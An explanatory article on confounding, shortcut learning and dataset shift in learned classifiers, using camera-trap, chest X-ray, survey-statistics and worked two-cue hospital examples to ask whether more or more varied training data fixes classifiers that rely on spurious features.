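# Confounding and dataset shift in learned classifiers: whether more and more varied training data corrects them

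## What confounding and dataset shift are, and why more data is the usual answer

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a piece of text, to one of several classes. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples that come from particular sources, such as certain hospitals, farms, cameras or websites. If a source leaves traces in the input and is associated with some classes more than others, a classifier can learn to recognise the traces instead of the classes. This problem is called confounding. It does little visible harm while new inputs come from the same sources, but much more when they come from elsewhere. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. The usual advice is to train on more data from more sources.

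### Animals at unfamiliar locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, on photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". For another seaside picture, the closest label it returned was "mammal".

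A few photographs are weak evidence, so the same researchers measured the effect with camera traps, which are cameras that biologists fix in the wild and that heat or motion triggers. Camera traps suit this test because the background hardly changes between images and no photographer chooses the framing. The researchers took 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They used nine randomly chosen locations only for testing and one more to decide when to stop training. At the other ten, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. Because all the locations were in one region, the species stayed much the same while the surroundings changed. The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs.

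| What the classifier received | Error at locations seen in training | Error at unseen locations | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |

Cropping removes most of the background and more than halves the error at both familiar and new locations, but the relative gap between them widens. The background therefore can't be the whole explanation. Cropped images still reflect the lighting, the viewpoint and the type of camera (some used infrared, others a white flash). The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, and Beery and colleagues concluded that it probably doesn't explain the gap either. They also estimated that a class needs 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as it reaches with 500 at familiar ones. That factor of 20 is rough because the lines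 used to estimate it fit the data loosely (an average r² of 0.26).

The test at the nine unseen locations is a held-out source test, which uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training. Such tests were rare in this field. One earlier system had reached 94.9% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of over three million camera-trap images from the African savanna, but its developers reported no results for unseen locations. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) found that the developers of most proposed systems trained and tested them at the same cameras. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the images from the Southwest for this kind of test, pairing them with the Serengeti images to study transfer between continents.

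### Why training and ordinary testing both miss the fault

Training means adjusting the parameters θ of a model f until its average error on the n training examples is as small as possible. For inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ and a function ℓ that scores each mistake, the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This average contains no information about which part of a picture is the animal and which is the hillside behind it. Any property that lowers the average is useful, and if two properties lower it equally, the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

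Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) were each enough to tell the two classes apart. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new drawings with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class.

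Developers normally check a classifier on a part of the data that they set aside at random before training. The random split is there to catch a model that has merely memorised its examples, and it does catch that. It can't reveal a reliance on position, because it gives both parts the same distribution and hence the same coincidences. Suppose 99 of every 100 cows in a collection stand on grass. Then about 99 of every 100 cows in the test part do too, and a rule that calls grass "cow" finds 99% of the cows while missing every one on a beach. For this reason researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and context where the model does worst. Here it is zero. (The measure helps only if the test set contains some beach cows and someone has recorded where they stand.)

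### Terms for the parts of the problem

Geirhos and colleagues retell a case that shows how confounding and dataset shift are related. A classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that appears on the scan, and to use the pneumonia rate there in its predictions.

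The hospital is the confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label, which makes them correlate for reasons other than the one of interest. The token is part of the context, which is whatever surrounds the thing to be classified. It is also a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. The marks the disease leaves in the lung are core features, whose relation to the class holds in every context of interest. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as predicting pneumonia from the token, is a shortcut. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) formally defines a shortcut as a solution that does well on the training distribution but, on a shifted distribution, has a far larger error than the best solution.

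The words "of interest" matter in these definitions because whether a feature counts as spurious depends on where people intend to use the classifier, and the training data do not contain that information. For example, grass is a good sign of a cow if the classifier will only be used on photos of one pasture.

Sometimes the recorded label is itself confounded, meaning that it depends systematically on the context and so differs from the quantity the classifier should predict. In Snapshot Serengeti, cameras take photos in bursts, and annotators gave one species tag to each group of up to ten frames. Beery and colleagues point out that the animal may be present in only a few of those frames, so an empty stretch of savanna can be tagged "zebra" because a zebra walked past a moment earlier. A classifier that learns where zebras are common, and names the species from an empty frame, will score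 as correct, and testing it on more frames tagged the same way would not reveal the error.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Statisticians describe the data by a joint distribution of inputs x and classes y, and they sort shifts by which part of it changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a camera at a new location photographs different hillsides in different lighting, but the correct label for a picture of a coyote is still "coyote".

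In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while the inputs within each class look the same. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tabulated disease rates in four public collections of chest X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the images in MIMIC and 1.31% in NIH. A classifier trained on data with the higher rate will tend to report too much pneumonia where the disease is rarer, even if the scans are otherwise alike.

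A shift in the relation between input and class, sometimes called concept shift, changes P(y|x), so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, the empty savanna frame may be labeled "zebra" under the Serengeti tags, but it is labeled "empty" in a collection with frame-by-frame labels.

Real changes of setting usually mix these kinds of shift. A new hospital has different scanners, different patients and perhaps different diagnostic habits. The kind of shift also depends on which features one considers. The cow on the beach is a shift of the inputs if one considers the whole picture, which still shows a cow. But a classifier that uses only the grass faces a changed relation between grass and cows, even though the full image would still be enough to identify the cow.

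### What "more data" can mean

The advice to collect more data covers three different actions, and they need not have the same effect.

One way to add data is to collect more examples from the same source, which increases n but leaves the distribution fixed. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, note that most claims about the benefits of scale concern this setting, with a test set from roughly the same distribution. In the supplement to the camera-trap study, Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the images available at each location. Accuracy on cropped images from unseen locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, respectively. Because the second doubling added less than half a point, they inferred that more images per location would not solve the problem.

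Another way to get more data is to add sources. This changes both the size and the composition of the training set, so it is hard to say which caused any improvement. When Beery and colleagues varied the number of training locations from one to ten, performance at unseen locations was stable beyond two locations. They expected the gap between familiar and unseen locations to narrow with many more than ten. They could not check this in their experiment, and ten cameras in one region are a weak test of whether variety helps.

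The last is to add counterexamples, which are training examples where the spurious feature suggests the wrong class, such as a cow on a beach. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines their proportion as ρ = 1 − P(y = b), where y is the true class and b is the class that the spurious feature suggests. A learner can use these examples to avoid relying on the spurious feature.

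A dataset of 100,000 images with ρ = 1% contains 1,000 counterexamples. Ten times as many images from the same source would contain 10,000, but ρ would still be 1%. The shortcut would still be wrong on one image in a hundred, so its average error would be unchanged. The model would, however, have more beach cows from which it could learn what a cow looks like away from grass.

More sources do not guarantee more counterexamples. Photographs from a thousand dairy farms may include no cow off the grass, while an afternoon spent photographing one herd on a beach adds hundreds of counterexamples. A related condition, overlap, holds when every class occurs in every context in the training data. New sources can establish overlap, but they can also introduce a spurious feature that no single source had. For example, when two hospitals with different disease rates merge their X-rays, the hospital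 becomes a predictor of the disease.

### Where the advice comes from

The belief in more data has a respectable origin in research on speech recognition and machine translation. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) reviewed this work in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* and concluded that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They found a trillion-word web corpus, full of errors and without careful annotation, more useful than a clean corpus a millionth of the size.

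The best reason Halevy and colleagues gave is that much web data consists of events that are individually rare but collectively common, and a large enough collection captures them. They did not discuss confounding, but their argument applies to it too, since a large enough set of cow photographs will include some taken on beaches. They also thought that many tasks have a threshold above which there is enough data. Their example was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that fills holes in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. It gave poor results with thousands of photographs and good ones with millions.

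The same article attributes the success of translation and transcription to the fact that people do these tasks every day for their own purposes, leaving behind many examples of exactly the behaviour to be automated. Later appeals to the article tend to omit this condition. The article lists document classification among the tasks that lack such a supply, because skilled people must annotate the examples. A medical classifier is in much the same position, with the added difficulty that the annotation happens at particular hospitals.

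For images, the standard reference is *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), by Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues. They trained networks on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images with automatic labels, about 20% of which were wrong, and then trained them further on standard benchmarks. They compared subsets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images and found that object detection performance grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. On COCO, a detection benchmark, the score rose from 34.3 with ImageNet alone to 37.4 with ImageNet and JFT-300M together. They suggested that enough data can make up for errors in the labels, and thought their figures were underestimates because they had not been able to tune the training for such a large collection.

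*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review, reports that a second team found the same logarithmic growth with Instagram images, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that a collection of nearly three billion images still gave a better model than JFT-300M. These results are strong evidence about benchmark accuracy but weaker evidence about shift, because Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training images before testing, so training always included images from the same source as the test data. Geirhos and colleagues saw no sign that shortcut opportunities disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

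In medicine, people merge data for a more practical reason. A single hospital may have few patients with a given disease or from some demographic group, and Shen and colleagues describe adding other hospitals' records as the easiest solution. Training one model on the merged data of several sources is called pooling. It can take years of planning and work on common standards, so people who undertake it presumably expect it to help. Compton and colleagues, who dispute the advice, cite Sun and colleagues for the common suggestion that labelled data from additional sources improves generalisation. Sun and colleagues' 2017 experiments did not involve hospitals or test the model on a held-out source. The advice is still current, though, and *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists greater data diversity among the typical fixes for shortcuts.

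Researchers disagree about how far such repairs can go. Some think scale and variety are enough, because a large enough dataset contains unusual combinations of class and context as well as common ones, and a model with enough capacity can learn from them. The best support for this view is the rare-events argument of Halevy and colleagues and the steady gains from web-scale training.

Others hold that the composition of the data matters more than its size, so a small dataset in which class and context vary independently may work better than a large one in which they are correlated. Many remedies rest on this idea. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes changing the training distribution, by augmentation, resampling or reweighting, as one prominent direction.

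The remaining view is that a dataset of any size can support several rules equally well, so someone has to either supply causal assumptions about which features will stay predictive or test the classifier where it will be used. Geirhos and colleagues argue that assumptions are needed. Only a test away from the training sites can reveal a result like the doubled error rates at the nine unseen camera locations.

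## Theory: what more examples from the same source can and cannot change

A small artificial example shows why more data from one source may not help. Suppose a classifier must decide from a scan whether a patient has a disease that half of the patients have. The scan contains two cues, each pointing to either "diseased" or "healthy". The lesion cue, a mark in the tissue, is a core feature and agrees with the true class in 80% of cases at every hospital. The background cue, the type of scanner, is a spurious feature. It agrees with the true class in 95% of the training cases, because the hospital that supplied them sends its sickest patients to one machine. Where people will use the classifier, the background cue agrees in only 50% of cases. The cues are independent given the class, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

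### The best rule on the training distribution

Because the classes are equally common, the odds that a cue is right are its rate of agreement divided by its rate of disagreement. These odds are 4 to 1 (0.80/0.20) for the lesion cue and 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05) for the background. Odds from independent cues multiply, so if both cues point to disease, the odds of disease are 4 × 19, or 76 to 1. If the background points to disease and the lesion cue to health, the odds are 19/4, or 4.75 to 1, in favour of disease. The best rule on the training distribution therefore follows the background whenever the cues conflict, so the lesion cue never changes a decision.

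| Which cues are right | Share of training cases | Share of cases in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 76% | 40% |
| Background only | 19% | 10% |
| Lesion cue only | 4% | 40% |
| Neither | 1% | 10% |
| **Accuracy when following the background** | **95%** | **50%** |
| **Accuracy when following the lesion cue** | **80%** | **80%** |

In training, following the background is 15 points more accurate than following the other cue, but in use it is 30 points less accurate and does no better than chance. No rule that uses these two cues does better on the training distribution, so the poor accuracy in use isn't a failure of learning.

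More examples only make the estimate behind this rule more precise. The standard error of the background's estimated agreement rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 examples and about 0.02 with a million. The estimate approaches 95%, which is the correct rate for the training hospital but no guide to the rate at other hospitals.

More data from the same source makes a learner less likely to follow the lesion cue because of a lucky sampling error. About 26 training examples will include, on average, three patients whose background points to disease and whose lesion cue points to health. The chance that most of those three are healthy is 8%. If they are, a learner that goes by the majority will follow the lesion cue in such cases. With 11 such patients, which takes about 100 examples, the chance that most are healthy falls to 0.6%.

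### Two kinds of error

Let ε_T(h) be the error of a rule h in use. Let h_n be the rule learned from n examples, h_S the best rule on the training distribution, and h_T the best rule in use. Then

ε_T(h_n) − ε_T(h_T) = [ε_T(h_n) − ε_T(h_S)] + [ε_T(h_S) − ε_T(h_T)].

The first bracket is sampling error, which arises because the learner is trained on only n examples. It shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second bracket is the error due to training on the wrong distribution, and it does not depend on n. In the example it is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 at every sample size.

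A learning curve measured in use would therefore flatten 30 points short of the best achievable accuracy, while the curve on a random test split rose to 95%. The accuracy that Beery and colleagues measured at unseen camera locations flattened in this way as they added images. (A curve can flatten for other reasons too, such as a model that is too small.)

### What survey statistics adds

Survey researchers have long dealt with large samples from the wrong distribution. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average. Take a population of N people, of whom n end up in the data, and let G be the quantity to average, such as 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else. Then

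(sample average of G) − (population average of G) = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

- ρ is the data defect correlation. Let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. Then ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population, and it measures how strongly being in the data depends on the answer.
- f = n/N is the fraction of the population in the data, so the middle factor measures quantity.
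- σ is the standard deviation of G in the population. It measures the difficulty of the problem, since one person is enough if everyone is alike.

The identity follows because the difference between the averages equals the covariance of R and G divided by f, and that covariance is ρσ times the standard deviation of R, √(f(1 − f)). The identity holds however people got into the data, but only if their recorded answers are true.

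Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny. The average of ρ² under simple random sampling is 1/(N − 1), so among the 140 million or so Americans who voted in 2016 a typical ρ would be below 0.0001. When people choose for themselves whether to respond, nothing forces ρ to be that small. Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. It is approximately

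n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

"Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)" (Meng, 2018) used a large election study to estimate the correlation between whether a person responds and whether they intend to vote for Donald Trump. The estimate was about −0.005. With a correlation that small, a survey of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would still be only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. The correlation can't be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded and the correlation also depends on the people who didn't.

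*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied the identity to three online surveys of American adults. It used official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as an independent benchmark.

| Survey | Approximate responses per round | Error in mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
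| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points |

The two larger surveys overestimated uptake, and their margins of error were far too narrow to cover the error. In April, the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. Even if the official counts were off by 5%, its error in May would still be 14 to 20 points. The smaller Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

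Axios–Ipsos recruited people by postal address and gave tablets and internet access to those without a connection at home. Its small size does not explain its accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the benchmark. Correcting for known imbalances was not enough either. The Census Bureau weighted its responses by education and race, but its survey still overestimated uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May.

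The designers of the Facebook survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), objected to the framework in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft. They accepted that their survey overestimated uptake. But they had built it to follow trends and compare places, and a constant bias cancels out of such comparisons. By early May, the rank correlation between their state estimates and the official ones had reached 0.8. By the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match the survey's ranking of the states. Bradley and colleagues also found good agreement on the ranking in May (0.78, up from 0.31 in March), but the survey overestimated how fast uptake rose, so its bias was not constant over time.

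Both sides have a point, because an effective sample size applies to one question, and the same data can be far more informative about another. But this defence doesn't help the two-cue classifier, which has to tell diseased from healthy patients. The background differs between those two groups, so the bias does not cancel.

Meng's identity applies to a classifier if G is 1 for each case a given rule gets wrong and 0 for each case it gets right. The background rule has an error rate of 0.05 in the training data and 0.50 in the population where people will use it, a difference of −0.45. With σ = 0.5 and 1% of the population in the training data, ρ is about −0.09. Shen and colleagues cite both survey studies when they warn that more examples from an unrepresentative source may make a model worse. In the two-cue example, extra data lowers accuracy only slightly, by removing the lucky mistakes.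 The greater harm is misplaced confidence, because the interval around the 95% accuracy measured on the training source keeps narrowing while accuracy in use is 50%.

A blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), explains that a survey of 99% of a population has almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased, and that people wrongly extend this intuition to samples that are merely big. A classifier can't be trained on nearly its whole population, because that population includes all the scans that hospitals have yet to take.

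### A bound on the error after a shift

Learning theorists ask a related question about rules instead of averages: how bad can a rule's error be on a new distribution, given its error on the old one? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the training distribution, T the distribution in use, and H the set of rules from which the learner chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

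ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(S, T) + 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′) + λ.

| Term | Meaning | Value for the background rule | What more data does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε_S(h) | Error on the training distribution | 0.05 | Helps the learner find the rule in H with the lowest value, but can't go below it |
| ½ d̂(S, T) | Largest difference between S and T in how often two rules in H disagree, estimated from unlabelled inputs | 0.27 | Makes the estimate more exact without reducing the true difference |
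| The square root | Allowance for estimating d̂ from m′ unlabelled inputs of each distribution, where d measures the complexity of H | 0 in the limit | Shrinks it towards zero |
| λ | Error on S plus error on T for the rule in H where this sum is lowest | 0.40 | Nothing |

The values follow from the earlier table. The two cues conflict in 23% of training cases and 50% of cases in use, a difference of 0.27. The rule with the lowest combined error follows the lesion cue and has an error of 0.20 on each distribution. For the background rule, the bound is 0.72 and the true error is 0.50, so the bound holds but is loose.

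For the lesion rule, the sum is 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.87, although its true error is only 0.20. This bound is higher than the background rule's, even though the lesion rule is better. Only ε_S(h) depends on which rule the learner picks, so the rule with the lowest bound is the one with the lowest training error, which is the background rule. The bound limits the error after a shift, but it doesn't help to choose between a core feature and a shortcut.

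Ben-David and colleagues also considered a learner that has some labelled examples from T and can decide how much weight to give the data from S. The total divergence between the distributions, A, is roughly ½ d̂ + λ. Once there are more than about d/A² labelled examples from T, the best weight for the data from S is zero, even if S provides infinitely many examples. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 examples.

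The same pattern appeared in an experiment on Amazon product reviews, where linear classifiers learned to tell positive from negative reviews of clothing with the help of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. With enough labelled clothing reviews, the best classifiers used only those, however many other reviews were available. The figure of 3,130 shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from minimising an upper bound on the error, but the reason for the pattern is more general. Data from a different distribution can reduce error only to some positive level, and they stop helping once the target data alone do better than that.

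### What the data can identify

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Without overlap, some of the quantities that matter here are not identifiable.

Suppose instead that all diseased patients go through scanner A and all healthy ones through scanner B, so the background agrees with the class in every training case, and that the lesion cue is also always right. Following the background and following the lesion cue then both give zero errors on any sample, however large. As with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues, both rules fit the data equally well, so which one the classifier learns depends on the model and the training procedure.

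The difficulty remains when the lesion is a weaker cue. Suppose the lesion mark agrees with the class in 80% of cases, and scanner A is used for every diseased patient and no healthy ones. The mark then also agrees with the scanner in 80% of cases. The disease may cause the mark, or scanner A may produce such marks regardless of disease. Images of healthy patients from scanner A would help distinguish these explanations, but the data contain none.

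With overlap, the training data are enough to tell whether the disease causes the mark or the mark follows the scanner. In the original example, 5% of the training cases are counterexamples, so 100,000 scans include about 5,000. The lesion cue is right in 80% of these if the disease causes the mark, but in only 20% if the mark follows the scanner. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two clearly.

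Ordinary training still follows the background, because doing so lowers the average error. Getting the lesion rule requires changing what the learner minimises. One way is to give each counterexample a weight of 10 and every other example a weight of about 0.53. The background then predicts the label correctly in exactly half of the weighted data, and the best rule follows the lesion cue. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 100,000 weighted scans give about as much precision as 19,000 equally weighted ones. Extra data from the same source help here by making up for that loss.

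Reweighting requires someone to know which cue is the background, and unlabelled scans from the new hospital would not show this. They would show only that the cues now agree in 50% of cases instead of 77%. Agreement would fall to 50% if the background had become uninformative while the lesion cue stayed the same, or if the lesion cue had become uninformative while the background stayed at 95%. The two cases produce exactly the same distribution of unlabelled scans. Following the background gives 50% accuracy in the first case and 95% in the second, so choosing which cue to follow requires either labels from the new hospital or an assumption about which cue's relation to the label is stable.

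### When the class causes the input

Knowledge of causes can supply that assumption. In diagnosis, the disease produces the signs that appear on the scan, so the classifier infers a cause from its effects, which researchers call the anti-causal setting. How a disease marks tissue depends on biology and should be much the same at another hospital, whereas the choice of scanner for sick patients depends on local practice. This is a reason to expect P(lesion cue | disease) to stay stable and P(scanner | disease) to change.

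The probability of disease given the lesion cue can change even when the lesions look the same, because by Bayes' rule it also depends on how common the disease is. When half the patients are diseased, 80% of those whose lesion cue points to disease have it. When 5% are diseased, only 17% of them do (0.04 out of 0.23). More scans from the original hospital would only give a better estimate of the 80%.

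When an annotator names the animal in a photograph, causation runs from the image to the label, so a change in which photographs people take need not change how the annotator labels each one.

Causal knowledge also affects which information the classifier should receive. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, studied a disease Y that affects a measurement X, with a further patient characteristic V, such as age or body mass index, that also affects X. They compared two relations between V and Y:

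- V and Y are merely associated through some other factor. A shift then changes P(V|Y), so the probability of disease given both X and V changes with it. Using V as an input can make the classifier less robust.
- V is a cause of Y. A high body mass index, for example, can contribute to a thickened heart muscle, and both affect an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). A shift then changes how common each value of V is, but leaves P(Y|V) and P(X|Y,V) alone. These two determine P(Y|X,V), so a classifier that uses both X and V stays correct, while one that uses only X generally does not.

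The scanner in the two-cue example fits the case of mere association. Blaas and colleagues simulated the case where V is a cause. In their simulation, V was 1 for 40% of the training patients, and the relation between X and Y reversed direction when V changed. A classifier using only X fell below chance once V was 1 for more than 80% of patients, while one using both X and V matched the best possible performance throughout. They also constructed a case where leaving V out made almost no difference, so the size of the problem depends on the specific numbers.

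The two relations call for opposite decisions about V, but a dataset from one hospital can show the same correlation between V and Y under either one. Blaas and colleagues outline a procedure for telling the relations apart, which requires data from the place where the classifier will be used.

### When more data does find the right rule

Collecting more data from the same source is the right advice under covariate shift with overlap in the inputs, where the correct label for each input stays the same and every input that can occur in use can also occur in training. Mohri's lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning* define a related problem called sample bias correction. The labelling again stays the same, but the condition on inputs is reversed, so that every input that can occur in training can also occur in use. The training data may then miss some inputs that occur in use, and more data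 from the same source would not supply them.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a strong result for a large set of covariate shift problems. Maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, finds the best predictor for the new distribution from the old data alone. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels, and flexible models are more likely to meet this condition. Up to logarithmic factors, the extra loss on the new distribution falls in proportion to

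Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training distribution and the distribution in use, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the parameters. The trace (Tr) is large if performance in use depends on parameters that the training data contain little information about, as when nearly every cow stands on grass. Rare combinations therefore raise the number of examples needed, but the loss still goes to zero as n grows. The same work proves that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Weighting examples by their importance in use, a common remedy for covariate shift, is less efficient here, but if the weights are bounded, it also works for models that are not well specified.

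The two-cue example satisfies the condition on inputs, because all four combinations of cues occur in training, but it violates the condition on labels. When the background points to disease and the lesion cue to health, 83% of patients in training have the disease, compared with 20% in use. A more flexible model would not help, because a table with one entry for each combination can already represent the training relation perfectly.

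A more accurate lesion cue changes the result. At 98% accuracy, its odds are 49 to 1, against 19 to 1 for the background, so the best rule on the training distribution follows the lesion cue whenever the two conflict and scores 98% in use as well. The probabilities it gives would still be wrong, because they would still depend on the background. At 100% accuracy, the lesion alone determines the class. The relation between input and label is then the same in training and in use, and training on more data converges on the right rule, provided that the labels are sound and the model can represent the lesion.

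The crossover is at 95%, the accuracy of the background cue in training. More data from the same source leads to the right decisions if the core feature predicts the recorded label better than the context does. Photographs of animals are likely to meet this condition, because a cow is still easy to recognize on a beach. Medical scans often do not, because the disease may be only faintly visible and the type of scanner may predict the diagnosis better in the training data.

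## Theory: what data from additional sources can and cannot change

Adding more scans from the same hospital does not change which rule is best on the training distribution. Adding scans from a second hospital alters that distribution and can change the best rule, depending on how the background of the scans relates to the disease there.

### Adding a hospital to the two-cue example

As before, the lesion cue is right in 80% of cases everywhere, and the background cue is right in 95% of cases at the original hospital and 50% when the classifier is deployed. A second hospital now contributes as many scans as the first. Half of its patients are also diseased, but its background cue is right with probability q.

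In the merged data, the background is right in (0.95 + q)/2 of cases and the lesion cue still in 80%. The cues also remain independent given the class, so the best rule again follows the more accurate cue whenever they conflict. It switches to the lesion cue when

(0.95 + q)/2 < 0.80, which means q < 0.65.

At that point accuracy in use jumps from 50% to 80%, but until then the decisions don't change. With q = 70%, for example, the background predicts the label correctly in 82.5% of the merged data, and the classifier makes the same decision in every case as it would have without the new hospital, but with less confidence.

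If the new hospital supplies a share w of the scans instead of half, the rule switches when w > 0.15/(0.95 − q). A hospital where the background is uninformative (q = 50%) must therefore supply more than a third of the scans. If q is 80% or higher, no share is large enough. Even after adding a thousand hospitals with an agreement of 85%, the background would still be the better predictor in the training set.

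Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a similar case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images from one source and 90% from the other, or 85% overall, so the best rule for the merged data follows the colour. A network trained on the merged data scored 87.4% on that data, but only 17.1% on a test set where colour and label agreed 10% of the time.

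### When the classifier can tell the hospitals apart

The calculation so far assumes that scans contain no information about which hospital they came from. Often they do, as with the metal token in the pneumonia case. The classifier can then learn a separate rule for each hospital, and ordinary training favors this. With q = 50%, following the background on scans from the original hospital and the lesion cue on scans from the new one gives 87.5% training accuracy, compared with 80% for following the lesion cue everywhere.

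The classifier's behavior on a new scan then depends on which training hospital's scans the new one resembles. In the table, we assume that half of the new scans resemble one hospital's and half resemble the other's.

| Background agreement at the new hospital (q) | Agreement in the merged data | Accuracy in use, one rule for both | Accuracy in use, separate rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
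| 70% | 82.5% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 80% | 65% |
| 5% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The separate rules halve the gain from the new hospital when q = 50% and remove it when q = 5%. At q = 5%, the background at the new hospital is wrong so often that the classifier does best by predicting the opposite of what it indicates there, which gives 95% accuracy at both training hospitals and 50% in use. The new hospital contributes the most counterexamples in this case, but a classifier that recognises the hospital learns nothing useful from them.

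Separate rules do better in the 70% row, because the lesion cue is the better guide at the new hospital even though the background is the better guide overall. So hiding the hospital's identity from the classifier isn't always an improvement. (If new scans resemble neither hospital, the training data don't determine which rule the classifier will apply.)

### How pooling creates a confounder

The example so far assumes that both hospitals have the same share of diseased patients. If the shares differ, merging the data can create a spurious feature that neither hospital's data had alone.

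Suppose that 20% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B have the disease, and that the hospitals supply equal numbers of scans. Each hospital's scanner gives its images a recognisable style, such as a certain contrast. Within either hospital, all the images share one style, so style carries no information about who is ill. In the merged data, style strongly predicts disease, because the odds of disease are 1 to 4 for an image in A's style and 1 to 49 for one in B's, a ratio of about 12.

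Medical researchers often score a classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, counting ties as half. In the merged data, 91% of diseased patients come from A (0.20/0.22) and 55% of healthy ones come from B (0.98/1.78). A classifier that uses only the style therefore ranks a diseased-healthy pair correctly 50% of the time and ties 46% of the time, for an AUC of 0.73. Tested within either hospital, its AUC is 0.50, which is chance.

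Using the style can be correct, because it indicates which hospital the patient attends, and the odds of disease differ between hospitals. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has the disease are the likelihood ratio for the lesion cue (4 to 1 if it points to disease) times the odds of disease among that hospital's patients.

| Where the scan with a positive lesion cue comes from | True probability of disease | Estimate using the style | Estimate ignoring the style |
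| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A, as in training | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Hospital B, as in training | 7.5% | 7.5% | 33% |
| Hospital B, after it buys A's scanner | 7.5% | 50% | 33% |
| A new hospital with B's scanner and A's disease rate | 50% | 7.5% | 33% |

As long as the same two hospitals use the classifier and their disease rates don't change, the style improves the estimates, and a classifier that ignores it gives wrong estimates at both hospitals. Using the style does harm when it no longer indicates the same disease rate. In the last row, the classifier would give a low probability of disease to patients who have an even chance of being ill.

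A safer design gives the classifier the disease rate directly. Because both classes occur at both hospitals, developers can weight the training examples so that each hospital has the same rate. The style then no longer predicts disease, so the classifier learns how strongly the lesion cue indicates it, and each user multiplies the result by the local odds of disease. Without this overlap, for instance if hospital B supplied only healthy patients, no weighting could separate the effects of the disease from those of the hospital.

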